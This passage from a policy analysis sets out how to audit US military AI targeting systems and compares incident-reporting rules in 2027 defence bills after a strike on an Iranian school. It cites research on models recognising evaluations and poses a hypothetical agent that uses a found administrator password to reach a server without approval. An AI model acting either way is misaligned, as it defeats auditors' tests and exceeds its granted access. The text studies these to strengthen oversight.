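Time records would also settle how far apart the strikes were. A photograph caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentioned reports of two strikes about 40 minutes apart, while a munitions specialist consulted by Stewart and Ali thought the images and videos suggested near-simultaneous ones. If the gap was long, auditors would want to know whether anyone assessed the first strike before the second.

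Hegseth announced the formal investigation in March. Central Command, which carried out the strike, chose the investigating officer, a general from outside the command. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had put off a separate intelligence review. For several months, officials described the main report as nearly complete. In October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Hegseth told staff that they intended to hold it until after the elections at the earliest. There was no sign of it by early December. Both defence bills include provisions to force its release, and the House version would give the House committee the final report within 30 days of completion. In September, without waiting for the American report, United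 Nations investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

### Choosing a system and checking its approved use

An audit begins with a list of systems, and the Department's incomplete count of 378 AI uses is a starting point. Auditors can look for missing systems by comparing the list with contracts and cloud computing bills, since undeclared systems still use computers that somebody pays for. Two sections of the U.S. Senate defence bill would also help, though auditing is not their purpose. Section 1644 would require the Department to collect figures on AI computing use and transaction volume across all its branches to forecast demand, and section 1641 would create a registry of approved AI agents that tracks how much people use them.

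These provisions are meant to spread the use of AI, so the Department would still lack figures on mistakes. Section 1643, for instance, calls for yearly briefings on GenAI.mil, the Department's general chatbot platform. The briefings would have to cover the average length of prompts, their sophistication and how many users finish the training, but not how often the answers are wrong.

Next, the auditors decide which systems to examine. Three teams of four auditors, each team finishing two audits a year, would need 63 years to audit 378 uses. They should start with systems where a mistake could kill people, then prioritize those that handle many cases, have changed recently or have never had an outside test. Gillibrand's list of high-consequence uses is a reasonable basis for the first ranking.

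Auditors should be wary of the risk levels in the Senate bill. For autonomous weapons, the higher level depends on danger to human life. For other AI, it depends on whether the system uses protected personal data or whether its failure would severely affect the Department's ability to carry out the mission. A campaign can succeed even if a target recommender puts a school on the list, so such a system might be placed at the lower level. Auditors should rank systems themselves and choose perhaps one audit in five at random, so that no office can avoid scrutiny by describing its system as harmless.

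After choosing a system, auditors compare its approved use with its actual use. They read the approval documents, take a few hundred logged sessions and sort them by purpose, region and conditions. A model approved for summarising reports may turn out to be ranking people or buildings. Conditions matter as much as purpose. Snow halved Maven's accuracy in its early tests, so trials in clear weather would have been a poor guide to its performance in winter. Auditors should look for conditions that could similarly reduce the accuracy of the system they are reviewing.

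### How many cases to review

Suppose that a system supported 2,000 strikes and that 1% of the targets, or 20, were wrong. Auditors would have to review 277 cases, chosen at random without replacement, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

At two hours a case, reviewing 277 cases takes 554 hours, or about 14 working weeks for one person and three and a half for a team of four. Detecting rarer errors takes far more work.

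| Wrong targets among 2,000 | Chance that 277 random cases include at least one | Cases needed for a 95% chance | Working weeks for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (5%) | Over 99.9% | 58 | 3 |
| 20 (1%) | 95% | 277 | 14 |
| 10 (0.5%) | 78% | 517 | 26 |
| 2 (0.1%) | 26% | 1,553 | 78 |
| 1 (0.05%) | 14% | 1,900 | 95 |

The number of cases auditors need to sample depends little on the size of the pool. Just Security cites a count by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, of 17,000 targets struck by US and Israeli forces in Iran over 40 days. If AI had supported all of those strikes, auditors looking for a 1% error rate would need to sample only 296.

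If auditors review 300 of the 2,000 cases and find no errors, they can conclude with the usual 95% confidence only that no more than 18 targets, or nearly 1%, are wrong. An agency that described this as proof of perfect accuracy would be misusing the audit. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 80%, they need to review 375 cases to have the same chance of finding one.

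The last row of the table is the most worrying because Minab was a single site, and a random sample of 277 would have included any particular target only 14% of the time. Auditors should therefore review every case with a warning sign, such as old imagery, a conflicting note in another database, a school on a public map or an approval in under a minute, and sample the rest at random. If 120 of the 2,000 cases had a warning sign, the team could review all of them and draw the other 157 at random. The random sample could then detect error rates of about 1.9% or more among the remaining targets. This is less precise than drawing all 277 at random, but it is sensible when the worst errors probably leave traces, as at Minab, where the school was visible in commercial images.

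Before opening any file, auditors have to define what counts as an error. A useful definition would cover a misidentified object, a wrong location and a site record older than some fixed limit, even if the strike turned out to be lawful. Two people should judge a share of the cases separately, without knowing what the strike hit, because people find a mistake more obvious once they know the outcome. The pool should also include recommendations that officers rejected and sites that the software ignored, or the audit will miss whole classes of error. The auditors should draw the sample themselves, unlike Canada's surveillance reviewers, who had to rely on the signals agency to retrieve records.

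### Replay and realistic tests

For each doubtful case, the auditors put the original input and retrieved data into a test copy of the same model version, with the same settings. If the copy's answer is much the same as the logged one, the log is probably sound. If it isn't, either the record is incomplete or someone has changed the system since, and the auditors should find out which.

Auditors need to replay a case more than once because a language model's answers can vary from run to run. If a model makes a particular mistake in one run out of ten on average, auditors need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can then change one thing at a time. Correcting a site record shows whether bad data caused the error, and removing the image dates shows whether the model used them.

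Replay covers only situations that have already happened, while realistic testing puts the system in new ones, such as bad weather, decoys, broken data links, crowds of civilians, and tired staff working under time pressure. Section 1647 would make the operational test office responsible for such tests of covered AI, whatever type of contract the Department used to buy it. The office would have to do this with half the staff it used to have. Just Security considers Senator Schiff's proposal the most complete on testing, partly because it requires trials with a realistic civilian presence.

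Testers need cases where they already know the right answer. To test targeting software, they could assemble a few hundred sites whose use has changed, such as barracks that became housing, and mix them with sites that are still military. This would be a fair test of a feature Palantir added to Maven after Minab, which re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies. Without a test set, nobody can tell how many anomalies it missed or how many valid targets it wrongly flagged.

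Senator Slotkin's bill offers a standard for judging the results. Before the Secretary could waive the bill's ban on certain autonomous weapons, the Department would have to show that the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. The standard is sensible, but checking it takes many test cases. Testers need about 2,300 cases for the machine and another 2,300 for the human operators to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% error rate from a 2% one. When errors are rare, a claim that a system is as good as a human operator will often rest on too few cases.

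### Measuring whether human review is real

The Department's main answer to concerns about targeting software is that a person approves every target. Auditors can check what that approval is worth.

The logs show how long each approval took, from opening the file to pressing the button. An average can hide rushed approvals, so auditors should report the share that took less than a minute and whether the officer opened the underlying images. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account of how it used the system. A short final check can be legitimate if several colleagues have already studied the file, so auditors should add up the time spent by everyone who handled the target.

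The rejection rate is easy to count, but a low rate can mean either that the recommendations are good or that officers aren't checking them. Auditors can interpret it by comparing it with the error rate they estimate from their sample. If they estimate that 5% of recommendations were wrong and officers rejected 0.5%, the officers caught at most a tenth of the errors.

Planted errors give the clearest measure of how well reviewers catch mistakes. In an exercise, testers mix deliberately wrong recommendations with sound ones and count how many of the wrong ones the reviewers catch. Airport security agencies do something similar with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Military testers should not do this in live operations, because a planted target that a reviewer missed could end up on a real strike list.

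Suppose reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70%. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 55% to 82%. With 160 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to about 62% to 77%. In a campaign with 20 wrong recommendations among 2,000, reviewers who catch 70% would let six through. They would let through about nine if they caught 55%, or about four if they caught 82%.

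Auditors also need to measure how often officers reject sound recommendations, because an officer who rejects 30% of everything will catch about 30% of the planted errors without reading a single file. Operators who know that a test is under way will try harder than usual, so their measured detection rate is probably better than their everyday one. Commanders should receive results only for the unit as a whole, because officers who fear for their careers will put their effort into spotting the planted errors.

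### What research says about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. In a military example from March 2003, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

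*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports one of the largest experiments on a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the effect sizes may not carry over to soldiers. Still, the pattern suggests that short training courses might move operators from healthy suspicion to misplaced trust.

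Medicine offers closer evidence on trained experts reading images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test scans. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

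The effect is large, and experience only reduced it. But the researchers supplied wrong suggestions far more often than a good system would, and grading a scan on a scale leaves more room for persuasion than deciding whether a building is a school. An auditor cannot learn from either experiment how often a particular command's officers defer to Maven. The experiments are still a good reason to run planted-error tests separately for new and experienced staff, because an average could hide a group that catches almost nothing.

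### Interviews, draft findings and the reply

Auditors should interview people after the tests, when they know which cases to ask about. The most useful question may be what people think the software checks for them. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. Auditors should ask the operators, their commander, the contractor's on-site engineers and the official who manages the contract the same question, then compare their answers. Such interviews at Central Command in January might have shown that some staff expected stale records to trigger a warning.

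The auditors then write draft findings. US government auditing standards break a finding into four parts: the rule or standard, what the auditors found, the cause and the effect. For example, a finding might state that the approval document limits the system to imagery less than two years old, that 31 of 277 cases used older imagery, that the screen does not show image dates, and that in two cases the site had changed use. Each statement should cite particular records so that a cleared reader can check it, and should give the uncertainty of any number it reports.

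The agency gets the draft report and a deadline for its reply. GAO normally allows up to 30 days, which seems long enough here. Officials may correct facts, supply missing records and explain why they disagree, but they should have no power to change the conclusions. The auditors should attach the reply to the final report unedited. If they find a fault that could cause another wrongful strike, they should tell the commander and the head of the auditing body the same day, without waiting for the agency's reply.

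### Where an audit can go wrong

The hardest problem is that nobody may know the truth about a target. American auditors cannot visit a bombed building in Iran, and the intelligence that described it may itself be in doubt. They can use later satellite images, news reports and the work of outside groups, but some cases will remain undecided. Auditors should report those cases separately and never count them as correct. If they could not decide 40 of 277 cases and found no error in the rest, the share of wrong targets in the sample could be anywhere from zero to 14%.

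Missing logs cause a similar difficulty, and they are seldom missing at random. Systems fail to save records when networks are overloaded or staff improvise, which is also when mistakes are likely. Auditors should report the share of cases without a complete record as a finding in itself. A unit's failure to produce logs for a fifth of its strikes, for example, would be important even before auditors reviewed any targets.

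Developers may also replace the model during the audit. The May draft of the House bill set a goal of putting new AI systems on the Department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, according to the House Armed Services Committee. Even four reviewers would need most of that time for the casework alone. Auditors should therefore keep a copy of the version they started with, state which version each finding concerns, and run the same tests on its successor, which takes little work once the test set exists. The Senate's section 1647 could add to the problem. It would treat an approval as valid for three years and extend it to any "substantially similar variant", even though two versions of a language model can have the same name and similar scores and still fail on different cases. The section would also require further testing after changes to a system.

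A model may behave differently when it detects a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, the best model could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at it. A model that recognises an audit could answer more carefully than it does in operational use, with or without anything like intent.

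Replaying real cases is the best way to keep a model from recognising a test, because the inputs are identical to those it received in use. For invented cases, testers can copy the format, abbreviations and typing errors of real prompts, then ask the model in a separate session to guess which cases are tests. If it guesses correctly, the testers should rewrite them. They should also compare the model's error rate on invented cases with its rate in the logs. If the rate is much lower on the invented cases, the auditors should rely on the rate in the logs.

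## Deciding which incidents and near misses must be reported

Three audit teams that each finish two audits a year will not be present for most of the mistakes that AI systems make. They depend on operators and suppliers to report problems, and those people need to know which problems count, whom to tell and how soon. Both defence bills and Senator Gillibrand's separate bill contain such rules, but they cover different events, and in some circumstances none of them would require anyone to report a strike that killed civilians.

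### The House programme

The House rules are in section 1502 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the version that went to the House floor in June. The May draft from the House Armed Services Committee defined an AI incident in four parts. The first three covered unintended harm, operation outside approved limits and a serious loss of performance. The fourth covered near misses, in which a system's behaviour "could have resulted in significant unintended" harm under reasonably foreseeable circumstances.

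By June the definition had six parts. The committee had added systems that ignore an operator's command to disengage, and systems whose behaviour "raises concerns regarding system control and autonomy". The disengagement clause is easy to apply because officers can tell whether a drone stopped. The clause on control and autonomy is much harder, since two officers could watch the same AI agent and disagree about whether its behaviour raised concerns.

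The programme also covers vulnerabilities, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. These include any "systemic issue" in an AI system or a related component that could affect a mission or create a safety risk. At Minab, an analyst's remarks about the school were in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Under the House rules, an officer who noticed the missing connection before the war could have reported it as a vulnerability.

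Under the bill, the Secretary must require "prompt" reporting to a designated official, but the bill doesn't define "prompt" or name the people who must report. The Secretary could assign this duty to operators, their commanders or the offices that buy the software. Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could also report voluntarily through a protected channel. The bill sets no date for starting the programme.

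The official would sort each report by whether it needs a response across the Department, within one programme or only locally. The official must require a corrective action plan for Department-wide cases, and coordinates any retesting or limits on use for programme-level cases. The programme must also include a way to get and share relevant logs, system data and model information quickly. This could fill a serious gap, because Anthropic cannot see how military users prompt its models. But the section doesn't require anyone to keep the logs, and it is unclear whether developers would be allowed to see them.

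The congressional defence committees would receive an annual report from 2027 to 2031, with the number of incidents in each category and a summary of trends. The Department would have to describe an individual incident only if it killed or injured a member of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force. The Department could count incidents that killed only foreign civilians, its own civilian staff or its contractors without describing them.

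### The Senate repository and contractor rule

Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026) would create a repository of AI incidents. The Department's procedures would have to require reports of malfunctions that affect the use of force, anomalous weapon behaviour, and failures in human-machine interaction that weaken an operator's control. They would also have to require reports when a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked the target.

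The Senate's near-miss wording is the best in the three texts because an officer only has to compare the target with the orders, while the House definition requires the officer to imagine what might have happened.

Like the rest of section 1647, however, the repository covers only lethal autonomous weapons and AI that supports targeting from validation onwards. It would not record a model misreading an intercepted message or an agent damaging a network. It does cover some weapons that the bill exempts from review before fielding, such as certain defensive systems that intercept incoming attacks, because the bill's list of exceptions does not mention the repository.

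The Secretary would decide who reports, to whom and by when. The bill only calls for procedures modelled, where practicable, on aviation safety reporting. The defence committees would get a report on "the administration of this section" by 31 January each year until 2037, but it would not have to include any incidents.

Section 1634, a separate part of the Senate bill, would give large AI contractors 72 hours to report an acute national security risk. The Secretary would then have seven days to notify the two armed services committees. The section would apply to companies whose AI contracts with the Department total at least $100 million and that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a developer that did. A prime contractor that builds its software around another company's model could therefore have to report on that model. The Department would have 180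 days after enactment to write the regulations.

### The Gillibrand bill

Senator Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate puts the duty on companies that develop or provide advanced AI models to the Department. It lists seven kinds of incident:

| What the contractor must report | Initial report due after discovery |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or unauthorised access to them, including attempts by the model itself | 72 hours |
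| Attempts by a foreign adversary to obtain or influence sensitive AI information or systems | 72 hours |
| A compromise of the software, hardware, cloud or data used to build or run the model | 72 hours |
| Tampering with training data, system prompts, safety filters or monitoring | 72 hours |
| A serious vulnerability, such as a backdoor | 7 days |
| Worrying model behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised action, that the contractor had not already disclosed | 7 days |
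| Any other incident for which the Secretary decides that timely notice is necessary | None set |

The reports go to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Secretary must then pass them to the contracting officer, the chief digital and AI officer and several technical and security offices. Neither the inspector general nor the operational test office is on the list, though the Secretary could add them. The two armed services committees must be notified within seven days of the Department receiving an initial report or discovering the incident on its own.

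The bill covers theft and tampering well but includes little about mistakes in military use. It also applies only to models that the Secretary has designated as significant for national security, so if the Secretary designated none, the rules would cover nothing. Because of a drafting error, the deadline for telling Congress refers to reports "under subsection (b)", which deals with guidance, instead of subsection (c), which contains the reporting duty.

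| Rules | Who must report | To whom | How fast | When Congress hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House programme | Secretary decides | Official chosen by the Secretary | "Prompt" | Once a year, mostly as totals |
| Senate repository | Secretary decides | Central repository | No deadline | Once a year, perhaps without incidents |
| Senate contractor rule | Large AI contractors | Secretary | 72 hours for acute risks | Within 7 days of the notification |
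| Gillibrand bill | Companies supplying designated models | Under secretary for research and engineering | 72 hours or 7 days | Within 7 days of the report or the Department's own discovery |

All of these rules apply only to the Department of Defense, so they would cover the National Security Agency but not the CIA. None of them names the congressional intelligence committees as a recipient.

### Civilian harm and overreliance

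None of the three lists of reportable incidents mentions civilian harm. The House phrase "unintended operational, safety, or security harm" is broad enough to include civilian deaths, but only if the AI system "causes" them. If a strike like the one at Minab seemed to result from an outdated record, the unit could decide in good faith that the software had not caused the deaths and that there was no AI incident to report.

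The Senate repository would cover a strike on a school if a system within its scope selected the building, because the commander presumably did not intend to hit one. The strike might not count if staff picked the site and the software only displayed it. Gillibrand's definition covers model behaviour that threatens national security or the Department's "operations, personnel, or systems", a list that doesn't include civilians in the country under attack.

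Negotiators could solve most of this by replacing "causes" with "contributes to", and by requiring a report whenever a strike hits a civilian or a protected site after an AI system has processed the target. The investigation would then determine whether the software was at fault. The Department's separate process for assessing civilian harm can establish that civilians died without anyone examining the software, so it would not replace these reports. The two offices should share a case number.

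Overreliance is harder to define. The June version of the House bill added risks "arising from human-machine teaming" to the programme's purposes. But each part of its incident definition describes something an AI system does, so an officer's approval of a bad recommendation without reading the file may not count. Another section of the bill would require training in "calibrated reliance", meaning trust that matches how good the system is, but would not require anyone to record cases of overreliance.

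The Senate phrase about failures of human-machine interaction comes closer to covering an officer who carelessly presses "approve", but a Department lawyer could argue that it does not apply because the officer still has full control. Gillibrand's contractors would seldom know how carefully an officer had read a recommendation.

A workable rule would use facts that appear in the logs. For example, units could report any case where someone approved an AI recommendation when information on the same screen contradicted it. This would include approving a strike on a building with a playground in the attached image, whatever the reviewer was thinking. The reports will be incomplete because few people notice their own overreliance, so auditors would still need to measure it by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

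### A clinic on the target list

Suppose that on Wednesday 1 September 2027, with all of these rules in force, a targeting system recommends a building as a weapons store. An officer opens a recent image, sees ambulances at the door, finds that the building is a clinic and rejects the target.

Under the House bill this is a near miss, because a less careful officer could foreseeably have approved the strike. The unit should tell the designated official promptly. A conscientious unit would do so the same day, but if another unit waited until November, it would be hard to prove that it had broken the law. The bill doesn't require the official to tell the Secretary. Congress would see the clinic case as one more incident in the annual total. That total would arrive by 31 December 2027 (day 121) if the Department had not yet sent that year's report. Otherwise the committees might wait until the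 end of 2028 (day 487).

The Senate repository would record the clinic case if the software was helping to validate the target, because nobody intended to attack a clinic. If the software was only ranking sites for later validation, the case might fall outside the section. The next annual report would reach Congress by 31 January 2028 (day 152) but would not have to mention the case.

The contractor would probably know nothing about the clinic, so Gillibrand's 72-hour and seven-day deadlines would not start. Her bill requires procedures for having another person review anomalous outputs, but the matter could still stay inside the unit. The armed services committees would hear only if the Secretary decided that the incident needed timely notice, and then within seven days.

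All of these deadlines are too long to prevent a similar strike on another clinic. At the pace of the Iran war's first four days, the military would strike another 1,500 targets in 72 hours and 3,500 in seven days. If the clinic's outdated entry came from a database that other commands also used, they would need a warning within hours. The House bill lets its official issue alerts "as appropriate", but the final law should require a same-day alert when a fault could affect targeting elsewhere. A short message to other units with the building's record and the image that contradicted it would be enough, and the formal report could follow.

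### An agent with someone else's password

Suppose that on the same day an AI agent is updating software on a secret network. It runs into a permissions error, finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to access a server without approval. Staff notice that afternoon.

The House definition clearly covers this, as operation outside "authorized parameters". The password in the old file would also be a reportable vulnerability. But Congress would again learn of the event only through the annual totals, unless the Department chose to disclose more.

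The repository in the Senate bill would not cover the agent, which is neither a weapon nor a targeting tool, but the contractor rule might. If the event posed an acute national security risk, the Secretary would hear of it within three days of the contractor learning of it, and the committees within ten. For a less serious event, the contractor would only have to correct its general disclosures to the Department, which it must certify as accurate at least every 90 days. The Senate bill also calls for security standards for agents, including procedures for responding to unauthorised actions, but the Department would have until 15 December 2027 to issue them.

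Gillibrand's bill lists "unauthorized autonomous action" among the worrying behaviours. A contractor that discovered such an action would have seven days to report it, and the Secretary would then have seven days to tell the committees, so they would hear within 14 days of the discovery. If the Department's own staff discovered it first, the committees would have to hear within seven days. If the agent had tried to copy the model's weights, the contractor would have had only 72 hours to report it, and the committees would have heard within 10 days.

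| Rules | Clinic: Department leadership | Clinic: Congress | Agent: Department leadership | Agent: Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House programme | Designated official "promptly" | In annual totals, by day 121 or 487 | Designated official "promptly" | In annual totals, by day 121 or 487 |
| Senate repository | No fixed day, and only if the software supports validation | Annual report by day 152, which may omit it | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
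| Senate contractor rule | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply | Day 3 if the risk is acute, otherwise by about day 90 | Day 10 if the risk is acute |
| Gillibrand bill | No fixed day | Within 7 days, if the Secretary decides it needs notice | Day 7 | Day 14, or day 7 if the Department finds it first |

These deadlines run from discovery, so an unauthorised login that nobody noticed for 40 days could be reported to Congress 54 days after it happened without anyone being late. On a classified network, the supplier may never discover such a login unless the Department shares the logs.

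Gillibrand's bill also excuses contractors from reporting behaviour they have already disclosed. That is sensible for a known fault that the Department has accepted. But a developer could publish a document stating that its model sometimes uses credentials it finds, then argue that it had nothing new to report when the model did so on a secret network. The exemption should cover only the general tendency, and contractors should still have to report an actual login to a server.

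### Broad or narrow definitions

A broad definition can produce more reports than anyone can read. Suppose that 100,000 staff each ask a chatbot ten questions a day and that 1% of the answers contain a mistake. That makes 10,000 mistakes a day, nearly all of them trivial. The House bill limits the number of reports with words such as "materially" and "significant", but offices will interpret these words differently, so one office could send hundreds of reports a year while another using the same software sends none.

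A narrow list is easier to follow and to enforce, but it goes out of date. Drafters who had only chatbots in mind would hardly have thought to list an agent that used a stray password. It would be better to combine a general clause with a short list of events that always count:

- an AI-recommended target that turns out to be a protected site or the wrong object, whether or not anyone strikes it
- a death or serious injury in an operation where AI output was part of the decision
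- an AI system that keeps going after an operator tells it to stop
- an AI agent that uses access nobody gave it

Only some rejected targets are near misses. If officers reject 100 of 2,000 recommended targets, perhaps 80 are poor uses of a missile or impractical to strike in bad weather. The other 20 might be buildings that the software misidentified, and only these belong in the incident system. The software could prompt officers to choose a reason when they reject a target, which would take a few seconds and produce the reports almost automatically.

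The reporting threshold should also depend on what the system does. If a chatbot gets a date wrong in a meeting summary and the reader corrects it, no report is needed. But a wrong date on a satellite image in a target file should be reported even if the strike turned out to be lawful, because the same kind of error could lead to an unlawful strike.

### Who decides how serious an incident is

The House bill's three levels describe how widely the Department must respond, not how severe the event was. If a strike killed 100 civilians because of one uncorrected record, the official might call for only a local response, while a minor display fault in software that every command uses could need a Department-wide one. The levels are useful for assigning work, but committee members who saw only the totals for each level could mistake them for a severity scale.

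Other fields grade events by severity. The US military puts aviation mishaps in lettered classes, with Class A for those that kill someone, destroy an aircraft or exceed a set cost. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. US air traffic officials grade incursions by how close they came to a collision, so a near miss can receive the most serious grade.

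An AI reporting system needs to grade both actual and potential harm. The clinic event would score zero for actual harm and the highest grade for potential harm. The agent's login might score low for actual harm, if it changed nothing on the server, and fairly high for what it could have done with an administrator's password. The higher grade should set the reporting deadline. Otherwise a unit could reasonably put the clinic event at the bottom of its list because the officer did the job well and no harm occurred.

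The unit involved knows the most about the event and has the strongest reason to play it down. Under the House bill, an official chosen by the Secretary does the grading, which removes the unit's conflict of interest but not the Department's. Early grades are also unreliable even when everyone is honest. In 2011, Japanese authorities first rated the Fukushima nuclear accident 4 on the seven-point international scale, then raised it to 5 and, a month after the accident, to 7.

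The unit should therefore propose a grade with its first report. The central official should confirm or change it within a few days and revisit it when the investigation ends. The independent auditors could regrade a random sample each year without seeing the original grades. If their grades were regularly higher, the committees would know that the published totals understated the problem. The system should also keep every earlier grade so that later readers can see who lowered a grade and when.

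### Duplicate reports

One event can produce several reports. The unit, the prime contractor, the model's developer and the network's security staff might each report the agent's login. A contractor could also have more than one legal duty to report. The Department already requires defence contractors to report many cyber incidents within 72 hours, and both Gillibrand's bill and the Senate contractor rule leave other reporting duties in place.

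If the Department counted all four reports, one incident would look like four. Deleting three would be worse, because the developer may know why the model used the password while the security staff know what it opened. Each event should have one number, with all its reports attached. Both Senate texts would require contractors to state in their reports whether they had told another federal agency, which would help officials match the reports.

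The Department's annual report should count faults as well as incidents. If one bad update causes the same error in 40 units, that is one fault and 40 incidents. Reporting only the 40 incidents would suggest widespread carelessness, but readers need that figure to see how many people the fault affected.

### Reading a rising number

The House bill would give Congress the number of reports but not the amount of use. In the invented figures below, use of the Department's chatbot grows tenfold in a year, while the amount of targeting work stays the same.

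| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target recommendations | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Targeting incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Chatbot sessions | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chatbot incidents | 10 | 100 |
| All incidents | 20 | 120 |
| All incidents per 100,000 uses | 19.6 | 12.0 |
| Targeting incidents per 100,000 recommendations | 500 | 1,000 |

The annual report should give separate rates for each kind of use: per recommendation for targeting systems, per task for agents and per session for chatbots. Otherwise, a newspaper could correctly report that AI incidents had risen sixfold, and the Department could correctly reply that the rate had fallen by more than a third, but neither figure would show that targeting errors had doubled. The doubling could itself be due to chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least as large as 10 errors against 20 would still occur about one time in ten.

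The Senate bill's GenAI.mil briefings and its forecast of AI demand would supply some of the usage figures. But the bill does not require the briefings to give the total number of sessions, and neither provision mentions target recommendations, so Congress would have to request both counts explicitly. Some of the numbers would probably be secret, but cleared committee staff could calculate the rates.

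The military reports its serious aircraft mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, so a year with more flying does not automatically look more dangerous. A comparable rate is harder to define for AI, because a flight hour is a fairly consistent unit, while one AI session might be a spelling check and the next a plan for a cyber attack.

The number of reports also depends on people's willingness to report. Reports to a new system normally increase as people learn about it and begin to trust it, and a fall may mean that they have stopped bothering. Auditors can estimate the share of incidents that units report by searching a random sample of logs for incidents and checking how many are in the repository. If they find 25 incidents and units had reported five of them, the estimated share is 20%, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 39%. The 120 reports in year 2 would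 then represent roughly 300 to 1,350 incidents. Although this range is wide, it would show that the real total is probably well above 120.

The annual report should count deaths and strikes on the wrong target on their own line. Units are less likely to overlook them than minor faults, so a change in the reported number is more likely to reflect a real change in how often they happen.

### Contractors' objections

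Suppliers have good reason to worry about these rules because they are vague in places. The law firm Wiley noted this about the House programme, and it is also true of the contractor rules in the two Senate texts. A company could fail to report something that an official later decides was "materially concerning". To be safe, it might report every odd output, which would be unhelpful.

Gillibrand's bill deals with this by requiring the Department to issue guidance with examples within 90 days of enactment. But new contracts would have to include the reporting clause after only 30 days, so a company could have to comply for two months before the guidance is issued. Congress could start the duty when the guidance is issued, or give companies some protection for honest misjudgements until then.

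A supplier can also object that it should not have to report what it cannot see. The contractor deadlines partly address this, because they start only when the company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it. But with that rule alone, the Department would receive very few reports from classified networks. It should also give the developer's cleared staff the relevant logs after an incident, under the House bill's sharing mechanism. Some operations will be too sensitive for that, and the Department should file the reports on those itself.

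Reports could also expose trade secrets, a concern that came up when AI companies negotiated with outside evaluators. A report on a stolen model may describe the company's defences, and Gillibrand's bill would send it to at least six offices and two committees. The Department would have to write procedures to protect the information. It could also send the full technical details only to the security specialists and give everyone else a summary.

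Listing the contracting officer as the first recipient is a bigger problem. This is often the person with the most influence over whether the company keeps its contract, and nothing in Gillibrand's reporting section stops the Department from holding a report against the company. The House bill forbids adverse contract action based only on a good-faith report. The final law should extend that protection to mandatory reports, without shielding a company from the consequences of the fault itself.

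The companies that test their models most thoroughly may have the best objection to mandatory reporting. They will find the most worrying behaviour, report the most and look the least safe, while a careless competitor reports nothing. The Department should ask each supplier how much testing it did and compare reports per test. It should also run the same tests on every supplier's model. A company that reported nothing but failed many of those tests would have to explain the discrepancy.

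## Getting people to report errors and near misses

A reporting rule works only if people choose to follow it. An officer who notices that a recommended target is a clinic and rejects it may be the only person who knows about the near miss, and nobody would object if the officer moved on to the next file. Civil aviation has persuaded people to report near misses for 50 years. Its methods would need some changes on a classified network, where the computer records who did what and discussing an incident with the wrong person can be a crime.

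### Why people stay silent

Military law makes neglect of duty an offence, so an officer who reports approving a bad target may be admitting to one. Even without a charge, the report could hurt the officer's chances of promotion, because promotion boards read evaluations that the officer's superiors write, and those superiors may not welcome a report that makes their unit look careless. The report will usually also describe what colleagues did, and the officer has to keep working with them, perhaps in a war.

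In the 1990s the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in hospital nursing units and found more recorded errors in the units with better leadership. She concluded that nurses there were less afraid to admit mistakes.

Secrecy adds a difficulty that nurses do not face when they report errors. If the software relied on an intercepted message from a restricted compartment, describing the error to an official outside that compartment would be a security violation. Since keeping quiet would not be a violation, an officer who is unsure of the rules has a strong reason not to report it.

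Many people also never learn that an AI error occurred. An officer who approves a strike on a wrongly identified building may see only that the missile hit the building. Commanders could help by telling the staff who handled a target what investigators later found there.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

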